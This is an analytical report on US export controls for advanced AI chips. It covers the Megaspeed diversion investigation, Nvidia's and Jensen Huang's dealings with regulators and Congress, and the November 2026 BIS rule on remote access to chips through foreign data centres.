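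The Chip Security Act would make this compulsory. As introduced in 2025, the bill would require location verification on exported advanced chips and oblige exporters to tell BIS about credible signs of diversion. The reporting duty may matter as much as location verification, since it would have covered the kind of evidence that led Super Micro's staff to hold shipments. It would also protect compliance officers from pressure to keep quiet, because they could cite a legal obligation.

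The bill has support in both parties, but Congress had not passed it when Huang testified on 3 December 2026. At that hearing, Senator Warren said that Huang had successfully lobbied against chip provisions in the previous year's defence bill, and that she and her colleagues were working to pass them this time (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

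## The Megaspeed investigation and what Nvidia was told

The senators who questioned Jensen Huang in December 2026 focused mainly on one Nvidia customer, Megaspeed International. The Singapore company, which began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business, buys Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out the computing power to clients including Alibaba. Renting computing power in Malaysia to a Chinese company was not illegal in itself, though a US rule of 16 November 2026 addresses the practice. Investigators suspect that Megaspeed also moved some of the chips to China without a licence. Megaspeed denies this, and American prosecutors have announced no charges.

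### From a records request to a criminal case

The US Commerce and Justice departments gave the main dates in a joint statement in November 2026. According to Business Today, Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems detected signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singapore officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang), whom the departments call its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

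IBTimes UK's *Trump Was Briefed on Alleged Chinese Intelligence Operation Involving Nvidia CEO* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, traces the inquiry to an American official who found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Servers earn no rental income until they are installed, so either the building was not ready or the machines were going somewhere else. According to The Korea Times, Huang told senators that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, decided on the "no sell" listing after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. The government's request a month earlier may also have influenced Teter. The departments did not report whether Nvidia supplied the records.

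### Singapore's investigation

Singapore's police and customs had been investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, since February 2025. They were checking whether servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia had gone on to another country, contrary to the buyers' declarations. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, the day of the end-use check. Police interviewed Alice Huang that day and impounded her passport.

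In February 2026 police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence. They returned her passport and she left the same day. She received a stern warning and a ban on coming back because police judged that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed.

This outcome does not prove that the servers stayed in Malaysia. To find out, the police needed records from where the servers came from and where they ended up. They asked American officials to help them get information from Super Micro, and repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI from September 2025. The home affairs ministry says it received limited help. American prosecutors may have been protecting their own Super Micro case, but Singapore had to decide about Alice Huang without evidence the United States might have been able to obtain.

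Megaspeed has said Singapore's inquiry ended without action against it. The ministry said on 12 November that police were still investigating the company and six other people.

### Chips that arrived after the ban

Nvidia told the US government that its inspections had found Megaspeed's hardware where it was supposed to be. Bloomberg compared Nvidia's count with trade records and found that the count left out 50,000 chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Nvidia later said it had inspected other warehouses containing the missing hardware, but would not disclose how many chips it found.

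The "no sell" listing did not stop deliveries either. In November 2025, five months after the listing, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors into Malaysia, worth about $787 million. ImportGenius, a trade data firm cited by IBTimes UK, counted at least $4.8 billion of purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company between June 2024 and February 2026. That averages about $230 million a month, less than a third of the November 2025 figure.

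These records do not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban. The company says it has stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed except parts and replacement components that Commerce had permitted. A server maker could have had chips in stock or been filling an order from before June. But the imports show that one supplier's private ban was not enough to stop them. Nvidia also sent its partners a mixed signal, because Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026.

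Megaspeed's finances might have prompted questions even earlier. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in 2024 Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian company, Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as collateral. The loan gave a Chinese group's subsidiary a claim on a business that was buying restricted chips. A careful seller would have asked what would happen to the servers if Speedmatrix defaulted, though the loan is not evidence of diversion.

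In NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, Megaspeed responds that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations.

### Nvidia's lawyer and the investigators

In August 2025 Teter contacted Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the investigation. *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg account carried by Hindustan Times, relies on unnamed people, who say Teter wanted to know whether BIS had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. It had not. He also emailed BIS investigators to ask for a meeting. When they declined, he pointed out that Kessler had allowed him to contact them. The investigators forwarded the email to Kessler, who told them to continue according to the rules.

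In the weeks after Teter's call, according to the same people, BIS staff had to send every request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a rule that applied to no other company. They were also not allowed to mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix in external communications. Late in 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work on the case.

The Justice Department intervened partly because of a fear that Kessler's contact with Nvidia had tainted the investigation, according to The Wall Street Journal's reporting in Hindustan Times' *How Jensen Huang’s Affair Spiraled Into a National Security Nightmare*. Investigators had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject. But IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang* points out that the New York Times report on the episode did not establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the decision to suspend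 the Commerce inquiry.

Nvidia says a seller must resolve red flags before it ships or services anything, which can include asking agencies whether they need more information. This is a fair description of the rules, but it also shows a weakness in the American system. Because BIS both advises exporters and investigates them, an exporter can use the same phone call to request guidance and to try to learn about a criminal case. Asking whether Singapore had detained a customer's executive at America's request could serve either purpose.

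### What a defensive briefing can disclose

While BIS was examining Megaspeed's purchases, US intelligence agencies were monitoring Alice Huang and discovered her close relationship with Jensen Huang, but nobody warned him. In such a warning, called a defensive briefing, counterintelligence officers tell a person or company that a foreign intelligence service is targeting them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target* says agencies sometimes give these briefings, so they are discretionary.

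The case for a briefing is strongest when officials think the target is unaware of the approach and has something worth protecting. Officials can give general advice about phones, travel and new acquaintances who ask about unreleased products. They can also name the suspect, which helps the target far more but puts the investigation at much greater risk.

Tom's Guide's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reportedly targeted by suspected Chinese spy* explains that a warning to Jensen Huang could have revealed the surveillance of Alice Huang, who might have guessed the reason if he had abruptly broken off contact. A warning could also have harmed the criminal inquiry, because a witness who learns what investigators know may change his account, and Nvidia was a possible subject as well as a possible victim. Officials at first believed that Jensen Huang was unaware of her suspected intelligence role, but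 some later doubted it, and a briefing is hard to justify if it might alert a willing participant.

The argument for secrecy weakened after 24 June 2025. By that evening BIS had questioned Alice Huang and Singapore had taken her passport, so she knew that two governments were investigating Megaspeed. Officials still had a reason to hide that they were reading or listening to her communications. But they could have told Nvidia's general counsel that the company's senior executives should avoid private contact with people at companies under investigation. That advice would have revealed nothing Huang did not already know.

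Basic security advice would have revealed even less. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, said that Jensen Huang took his own devices to China and left them unattended, but Teter takes a separate phone, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. Swiss officers give small toolmakers this kind of advice without naming any suspect.

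### Who was told, and when

Accounts of who knew what come partly from sworn testimony and partly from anonymous sources, so they are not equally reliable.

| When | Who | What they learned | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Jensen Huang | Governments were investigating Megaspeed | His testimony |
| May 2025 | Nvidia | Commerce wanted its records of sales to Megaspeed | US joint statement |
| June 2025 | Tim Teter | Megaspeed had blocked some inspections | Huang's testimony |
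| About October 2025 | President Donald Trump | Intelligence agencies thought Alice Huang was gathering information for Beijing and was close to Jensen Huang | Unnamed sources |
| Spring 2026 | Senior US officials | A classified memo gave a similar warning | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | President Trump | Secretary of State Marco Rubio raised it on the flight to China | Unnamed sources |

Reuters could not confirm the reported warnings to Trump, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026), an aggregated account. Trump said he might have seen the memo, drafted under Rubio's supervision, but did not remember it. "Certainly, it didn't make much of an impact on me," he told reporters. The New York Times reported that Trump had been wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales or trade with China.

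In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies evade American export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had looked into Megaspeed and found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

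Huang had reason to be cautious even without a briefing. He testified that he had known about government investigations of Megaspeed since "sometime in 2024" but could not recall when he learned of his company's ban, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

### Whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence

US agencies largely agree that Alice Huang had contact with people linked to China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, but they disagree about what the contact shows. The News International's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's return* (2026) reports, citing two people briefed on the intelligence, that the FBI sees no evidence she was an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was unclear whether she was an asset. Rubio's memo reportedly cited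 intelligence that the ministry had recruited her to target Nvidia's chief executive.

At a closed briefing in late November, officials from several agencies told members of Congress that she had passed information to the ministry, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Romans z szefem Nvidii zlecili Chińczycy?* The officials had not established that anyone had instructed her to start the relationship. Beijing rejects the spying allegations as slander.

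These positions are closer than they sound, because a business executive could answer an intelligence officer's questions without working under his direction, and the word "asset" is used loosely for everything in between. What information she could have passed on matters more to Nvidia, but no one has established that publicly. Jensen Huang denies giving her anything sensitive.

### Eleven days

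Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November while it was still investigating him. According to the company statement that Mint printed, the board had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no national security risk.

HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates CEO Jensen Huang Amid National Security Fears and Spy Ties* gives the fullest account of the assurances, though again at second hand. Attorney General Todd Blanche reportedly assured the president and Vice President JD Vance that Huang was not the target or subject of any Justice Department investigation. Vance then sought confirmation for the board that the administration did not consider Huang a threat and that prosecutors would not charge him. Rubio took no part in these discussions.

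A prosecutor's statement about whether someone is under criminal investigation does not settle whether a foreign service obtained secrets through him, because he could have let them slip without committing a crime. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations asks whether the assurances came from a counterintelligence assessment or a political decision. The administration has not published the basis for the assurances.

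The board also created a National Security and Export Control Committee of independent directors and began looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. This is better than the arrangement at Super Micro, where executives could allegedly get a hold on a shipment lifted. But the new compliance officer will know that the board reinstated its chief executive before finishing its inquiry into him.

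### What Congress heard

Huang spent nearly twelve hours with House committee leaders on 1 December. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness" and complained that he kept saying he did not know or did not recall, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast found Teter much more forthcoming the next day.

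Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, while Teter said "it really wasn't him". Meeks concluded that there was "no real person in charge", according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. This is a politician's summary of a closed interview, but it fits with Nvidia's decision a week earlier to create the post of chief compliance officer.

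Teter also told the committees that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job on Nvidia's government relations team for China. She asked while he was in Beijing with Trump in May 2026, almost a year after Nvidia banned sales to her company and three months after Singapore barred her. The job might have brought her close to Nvidia's discussions of export policy. According to Meeks, Jensen Huang did not mention the request in his own interview.

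In the Senate, Huang said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had "never received a defensive intelligence briefing" about Alice Huang, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Senators reminded him of a November 2025 interview in which he had said there was no diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. He answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months before that interview, after Megaspeed blocked inspections, so Nvidia could hardly have been sure that no chips were being diverted.

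### Did cooperation work?

Nvidia can argue that it did what governments want suppliers to do. It banned sales to Megaspeed within about a month of Commerce's request, without waiting for an indictment or a legal order. The ban was expensive because Megaspeed had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. BIS did not restrict Megaspeed until November 2026, 17 months later.

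But what Nvidia learned was of limited use unless the government acted on it. Nvidia could refuse its own sales, but only BIS could require every exporter of American-controlled goods to get a licence, either by adding Megaspeed to the Entity List or by sending "is informed" letters to the server makers. Other agencies had reportedly proposed an Entity List entry, but Commerce had not acted. Cooperation led one supplier to decide quickly, but deliveries continued.

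On 23 November BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex. Alibaba calls Apex's listing an error. Megaspeed's listing may be weak. Chris McGuire, a former White House official for export controls, objected that BIS had not applied the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed, which extends US controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Without that rule, he argues in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), Megaspeed could still obtain chips made abroad unless another US rule covers them.

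### Was Nvidia too important to police?

The best evidence that Nvidia received special treatment is the reported order that BIS staff clear every request to the company with Kessler. In March 2025, he had urged his staff to talk less to exporters. A small manufacturer with a questionable customer could not expect to reach Kessler by phone and then cite his permission in an email to investigators.

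The government also had a financial interest in Nvidia's success. Under arrangements announced in 2025, it takes 25 per cent of the revenue from approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, the scandal reduced the company's value by $1.5 trillion, so any serious penalty would also hurt millions of shareholders. Senator Warren pointed to Nvidia's $25 million pledge for Trump's White House ballroom, although she offered no proof that it bought any particular decision.

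The delay in listing Megaspeed is weaker evidence. According to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks were also waiting. Reuters attributed the hold to the administration's wish to avoid tension with Beijing, so Megaspeed might have stayed off the list even if it had bought its chips from a much smaller company. The pause at BIS may also have an innocent explanation, since prosecutors often ask regulators to hold back while they build a criminal case.

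So far there is no public proof that Nvidia knowingly broke export law, and a government should not punish a supplier merely because a customer deceived it. The objection is that officials made it harder to find out whether Nvidia had been deceived. Edward Fishman, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Nvidia with the banks, which took American sanctions seriously only after years of aggressive enforcement. The government could fine a chip maker for proven violations without crippling it, just as BIS fined Bosch without putting it out of business.

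A simpler safeguard would be to separate advice from investigation. If Nvidia has a question about a red flag, an official who knows nothing about the criminal case could answer it in writing, and investigators could see the exchange without taking part. Nvidia would get guidance, and no one would have to guess what its general counsel and the head of BIS had said by phone.

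## The 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

A company can use an advanced chip without receiving it, which is why Megaspeed could legally rent computing power to Alibaba. Suppose an AI laboratory in Hangzhou rents a thousand Nvidia GPUs in a Malaysian data centre. Its engineers log in, upload their training data, run the machines for three months and download the finished model. If the laboratory had tried to buy the GPUs, the seller would have needed an American licence, which BIS would probably have refused. Renting them needed no licence, because the only export was the original shipment to the Malaysian operator.

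WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS abandoned much of that position in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Earlier attempts

The Commerce Department considered controlling computing services as early as the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded it had no authority to do so, according to Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not explain whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only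 rented it.

In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models with possible uses in cyber attacks. The proposal would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, but not a Malaysian company renting out its own servers.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over access to controlled technology through cloud services. BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bill has some support in both parties but had not become law when BIS issued its rule. Its sponsors face the same January deadline as those of the Chip Security Act.

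### The data-centre control

The new rule applies the licence requirement to chip exports, not to rental contracts. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

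The duty also covers chips that are already in place. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer within Thailand, and the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the hardware, and that the rule makes no exception for centres abroad run by American companies. Exporters must tell their customers about this duty when they sell the chips.

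Splitting capacity between buildings does not avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which share their workloads as one system even if only a digital network joins them. Two linked sites that each rent 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a Chinese company would together exceed the limit, though neither would alone. The same company could apparently rent 400 chips from each of five unrelated operators without taking any of them over the limit. It would struggle to train one large model across all five, because the connections between them would be too slow, but it could run five smaller experiments.

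The rule also covers indirect service through intermediaries. If a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners rents GPUs and trains a model for a Chinese client, the data centre is serving that client indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a BIS explanation that goes further and includes customers "providing SI models to" a Chinese company ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the government's term for AI). Read literally, this could affect a Swedish data centre if one of its tenants, a French developer, sells its model to a Chinese carmaker. The data centre would probably not know about the sale.

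According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. The laboratory in Hangzhou could therefore rent its thousand GPUs in Virginia without triggering the control. American investigators can obtain records from a company in Virginia much more easily than from one in Malaysia, but they still have to know which customer to ask about. A duty to identify foreign customers, as proposed in 2024, would help them find that customer.

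### Twelve million units of processing performance

The limit is 12 million total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS already uses to decide which chips to control. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, to exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough.

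What could a customer do with 758 H100s? Training rarely uses a chip's full speed, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The chips would perform

758 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Matching GPT-4's training at this rate would take more than two years, so a company that rents just under the limit from one data centre cannot train a leading model there in a reasonable time. It could still train smaller models, adapt an existing one or run one for its users.

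The limit is low for the cloud business. At the $350,000 per server assumed earlier, 95 servers cost about $33 million. They draw roughly one megawatt, whereas BIS asked exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed a customer more than twice as much TPP each year without a licence. The GB300 processors that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 alone would come to nearly 80 times the limit.

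A low limit makes it harder to split a large rental among many operators, but it also brings more ordinary contracts under the rule. Judging by the law firms' accounts, BIS has not published a calculation to justify 12 million rather than, say, 6 or 24 million. Such a calculation would let companies check whether the limit still makes sense as chips get faster and training methods improve.

### Recommender systems

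The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, posts and videos. The seller of the chips must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. According to Asianet Newsable, it also excludes recommenders with a built-in generative model.

BIS reasons that online shops and social media companies do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also lets data centres keep customers whose work has little to do with advanced models. But a customer can use the same GPUs to rank videos and train a chatbot on the same day. The exemption therefore depends heavily on the word "only", and an operator that rents out whole machines may have no way to check whether a customer meets that condition.

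### Ninety days for existing customers

To continue, data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect on 19 November. BIS took an average of 62 days to process applications in 2025, so at that pace an operator would have to apply by 17 December. A surge in applications could make the wait longer.

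The rule does not define "significant". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that the term probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. That seems sensible, but an operator renting 600 H100s to a Chinese company cannot be sure whether they count as significant. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that the rule does not identify the prohibition these licences would lift.

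Operators that miss the deadline face restrictions on future exports. This is a strong threat to a company that plans to expand, but a weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants. But even that company will eventually need spare parts and newer hardware. BIS can also add foreign companies to the Entity List if they help others evade the controls.

Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure computing capacity abroad before any rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Signing early may have gained them little, because the 90-day provision covers only data centres that were already providing the service, and those have only until February to get a licence.

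### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. It will decide on licences case by case, and National Law Review (2026) reports that the agency will consider how well each country's export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement. A government can therefore improve its own companies' chances of getting chips by helping American inspectors.

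Companies with an American headquarters or parent don't need this licence, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, their parent companies, the destination, the product and the quantity. Amazon could receive new chips for a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor there would have to apply for one. But the data-centre control would still apply if Amazon rented more than 12 million TPP of computing power from that centre to Chinese companies.

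The monthly reports would let BIS check a customer's orders against the customer's power supply, a test that OBON's orders reportedly failed. BIS would need to do this promptly, because a report on November's shipments arrives in December, when the servers may already have been sent elsewhere.

Fedasiuk says the four Southeast Asian countries have been hubs for shipping chips to China or renting them to Chinese laboratories. He finds Brazil harder to explain, but points out that it is a major computing hub with looser rules on disclosing who runs a company.

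### The United Arab Emirates

The rule treats the United Arab Emirates (UAE) more favourably than the five. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a group of close partners but restricted advanced chips to approved companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The November rule keeps this arrangement. Exporters need no licence when every party to the transaction is approved. They must apply for a licence for other transactions, but BIS will presume that it should approve them.

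In the five countries, a company's exemption depends on whether it is American, while in the UAE it depends on whether BIS has approved the company. Emirati companies can qualify. Approval does not by itself allow an operator to serve Chinese customers above the limit, because the data-centre control applies everywhere outside the United States.

Approving companies individually takes more work than checking where their headquarters are, but it is better for honest operators in Singapore or Malaysia because they can open their records to earn approval, whatever their nationality.

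### From advice to duty

BIS first addressed rented computing mostly by issuing warnings. In May 2025 it told exporters that a data centre planning to train AI models for a Chinese company was a red flag, since the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). In January 2026 BIS opened the way for some chip sales to China, but required the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register).

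The November rule makes such checks part of ordinary sales. An exporter that wants to show it did not know about a forbidden use must obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country owns or controls them. It must be able to give this information to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter is presumed to know of the forbidden use and may not ship until it has resolved the doubt or obtained a licence.

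Under the earlier advice, a server maker could excuse a data centre's silence about its customers as a business secret and send the goods. Now that silence can stop the sale, so a data centre that wants new hardware has a strong reason to find out who its customers are, even if its own government does not require it to.

But the duty can also produce paperwork that nobody verifies. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly answered the compliance staff's questions with forged leases. A data centre hiding its main customer could just as easily supply a false customer list, and the chip seller has no right to inspect the underlying contracts. The seller could ask an independent auditor to choose a few large accounts and trace their payments and owners. This would cost far less than checking every account and would be much harder to prepare for.

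### The self-disclosure problem

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 control. It now maintains that a chip has always been "for" a Chinese company if the company bought it or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The old and new controls therefore cover different arrangements. This table illustrates the difference for one Chinese company renting H100s abroad. A "yes" in either column means that a supplier who knows of the arrangement needs a licence.

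| Chips in the data centre | Chips the Chinese company rents | More than 12 million TPP? | More than half the centre's computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 600 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | No | No |

BIS says that companies that breached the older control under this interpretation should disclose it voluntarily. National Law Review objects that this makes the ban retroactive. The objection is fair because many companies had relied on BIS's own advice that renting out computing was not an export. They must now either report conduct they thought was lawful or leave it unreported and risk BIS finding out.

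The old contracts BIS wants are valuable because they would show which Chinese companies rented what, through whom and for how long. BIS would probably get more of them by promising not to penalise companies that relied on its advice if they disclose their past contracts by a fixed date. The promise could exclude anyone who hid a customer's identity. Without this promise, lawyers will tell many clients to wait and see whether a court accepts the new reading.

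### What a data centre can see

A data centre operator can see who signed the contract, which bank account paid, where the users appear to log in from, and how many chips they use. The operator can also measure electricity use and network traffic without reading any of the customer's files. If hundreds of chips run at a steady high load for weeks and constantly exchange data with one another, the customer is probably training a large model.

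The operator usually cannot see what the model is or who will receive it. Customers who rent whole servers control the software on them and can encrypt their data, and their contracts often forbid the operator to inspect it. Login addresses are weak evidence of a user's location because someone in Hangzhou can connect through a computer in Singapore.

Ownership is easier to check in principle, but a customer can put several companies between itself and its Chinese parent. BIS requires checks on control as well as ownership because it expects companies to restructure or spin off subsidiaries. It can also be hard to establish who is in charge of a data centre, because private equity firms, pension funds and cloud companies may all hold stakes in it, according to Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*.

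Fedasiuk thinks the checks need not cost much, since most companies should already have some idea who their customers are. That is probably true of direct customers, but less so of those customers' own customers, whom the rule also covers. A practical check would be whether an order fits the customer's business. For example, a start-up with six employees and no product that wants 800 GPUs for three months should be able to explain who is paying and what for.

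Usage records would help most if operators kept them and investigators could obtain them later. According to Fedasiuk, the White House said in autumn 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. If the operator had kept billing and load records, investigators could work out which account was used for the training and who had vouched for it.

### Southeast Asia's response

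Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded that his government could help American officials inspect companies there, though it does not enforce other countries' export controls (HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). He cited the country's laws and its reputation as a business hub. Singapore is also asking Washington to give its legitimate companies "trusted access".

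Wong disputed the impression that Singapore takes in huge numbers of chips. Sales billed there made up 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used in the country, and the great majority never entered it. Fedasiuk cites a similar revenue figure as a sign of how much computing Chinese laboratories rent in the region. The figure is poor evidence for that because it records where buyers were billed, but it does show that Singapore's companies know a lot about where chips go.

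Malaysia has more to lose because it built the most capacity and some of the demand came from China. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the rule. They will also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures could reveal servers that have never been switched on, but would not show who is using the rest.

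CNA's report from the day after the announcement contains no response from the Indonesian, Thai or Brazilian governments. It explains that Indonesia and Thailand may find the rule difficult because Indonesia has no dedicated export-control law and Thailand has not fully put its own into effect. In either country, a trader who sends chips onward may break American rules without clearly breaking local ones. The United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, which gives both governments a reason to close these gaps.

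### Cloud companies and China

Operators with many Chinese customers will suffer most. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects months of delay for new projects linked to China, partly because lenders will not commit money until they know when the chips will arrive. The rule will affect customers of American cloud companies much less. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States.

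Some data centres that depend on American hardware may refuse all Chinese customers, even a retailer with a lawful order, to avoid the checks. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, that Washington's message to anyone who wants its best chips is, in effect, that Chinese customers are not worth the trouble. The rule itself is less strict, because BIS will consider applications case by case and smaller rentals need no licence under the new control.

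China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The ministry has a legitimate complaint about the rule's reach, since the rule regulates a contract between a Malaysian computing provider and a Chinese customer that no American company signed. Washington answers that the provider could not offer the service without American technology, which the United States supplied on conditions.

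China can also make compliance risky. In May 2025 its Commerce Ministry warned that companies implementing American restrictions on Huawei chips might violate Chinese law. If it says the same about this rule, a Singaporean operator with business in both China and the United States could face a penalty whether or not it complies.

### Who will enforce it

Fedasiuk supports the rule but says that everything will depend on enforcement. BIS has to carry it out with an already stretched staff. It did not design the rule, which its announcement says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. Officials who had advised for years that cloud services were not exports must now tell companies the opposite.

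The government also issued the rule without first asking for public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule already applies, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it. The government had good reason to move quickly, because a long consultation would have given Chinese companies more time to secure capacity. But a consultation would have let data centres point out before November that "significant" needed a definition.

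A company that loses its Chinese customers may challenge the rule in court. BIS can clearly attach conditions to shipments of American chips, which it controls. Its authority is more doubtful when a foreign operator already holds the chips and only rents out time on them. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act would help the challenger, who could argue that the agency would not have sought this power if it already had it. Passing the bill would settle most of this argument for future cases.

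The rule could also increase smuggling. When Chinese companies could rent GPUs lawfully in Malaysia, many had less reason to buy smuggled ones. If the rule takes that option away, some will offer more for smuggled chips, and officials will have to catch a larger share of orders to make smuggling unprofitable. BIS therefore needs to watch shipments more closely while also starting to check tenants.

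## Theft and copying of know-how at frontier AI developers

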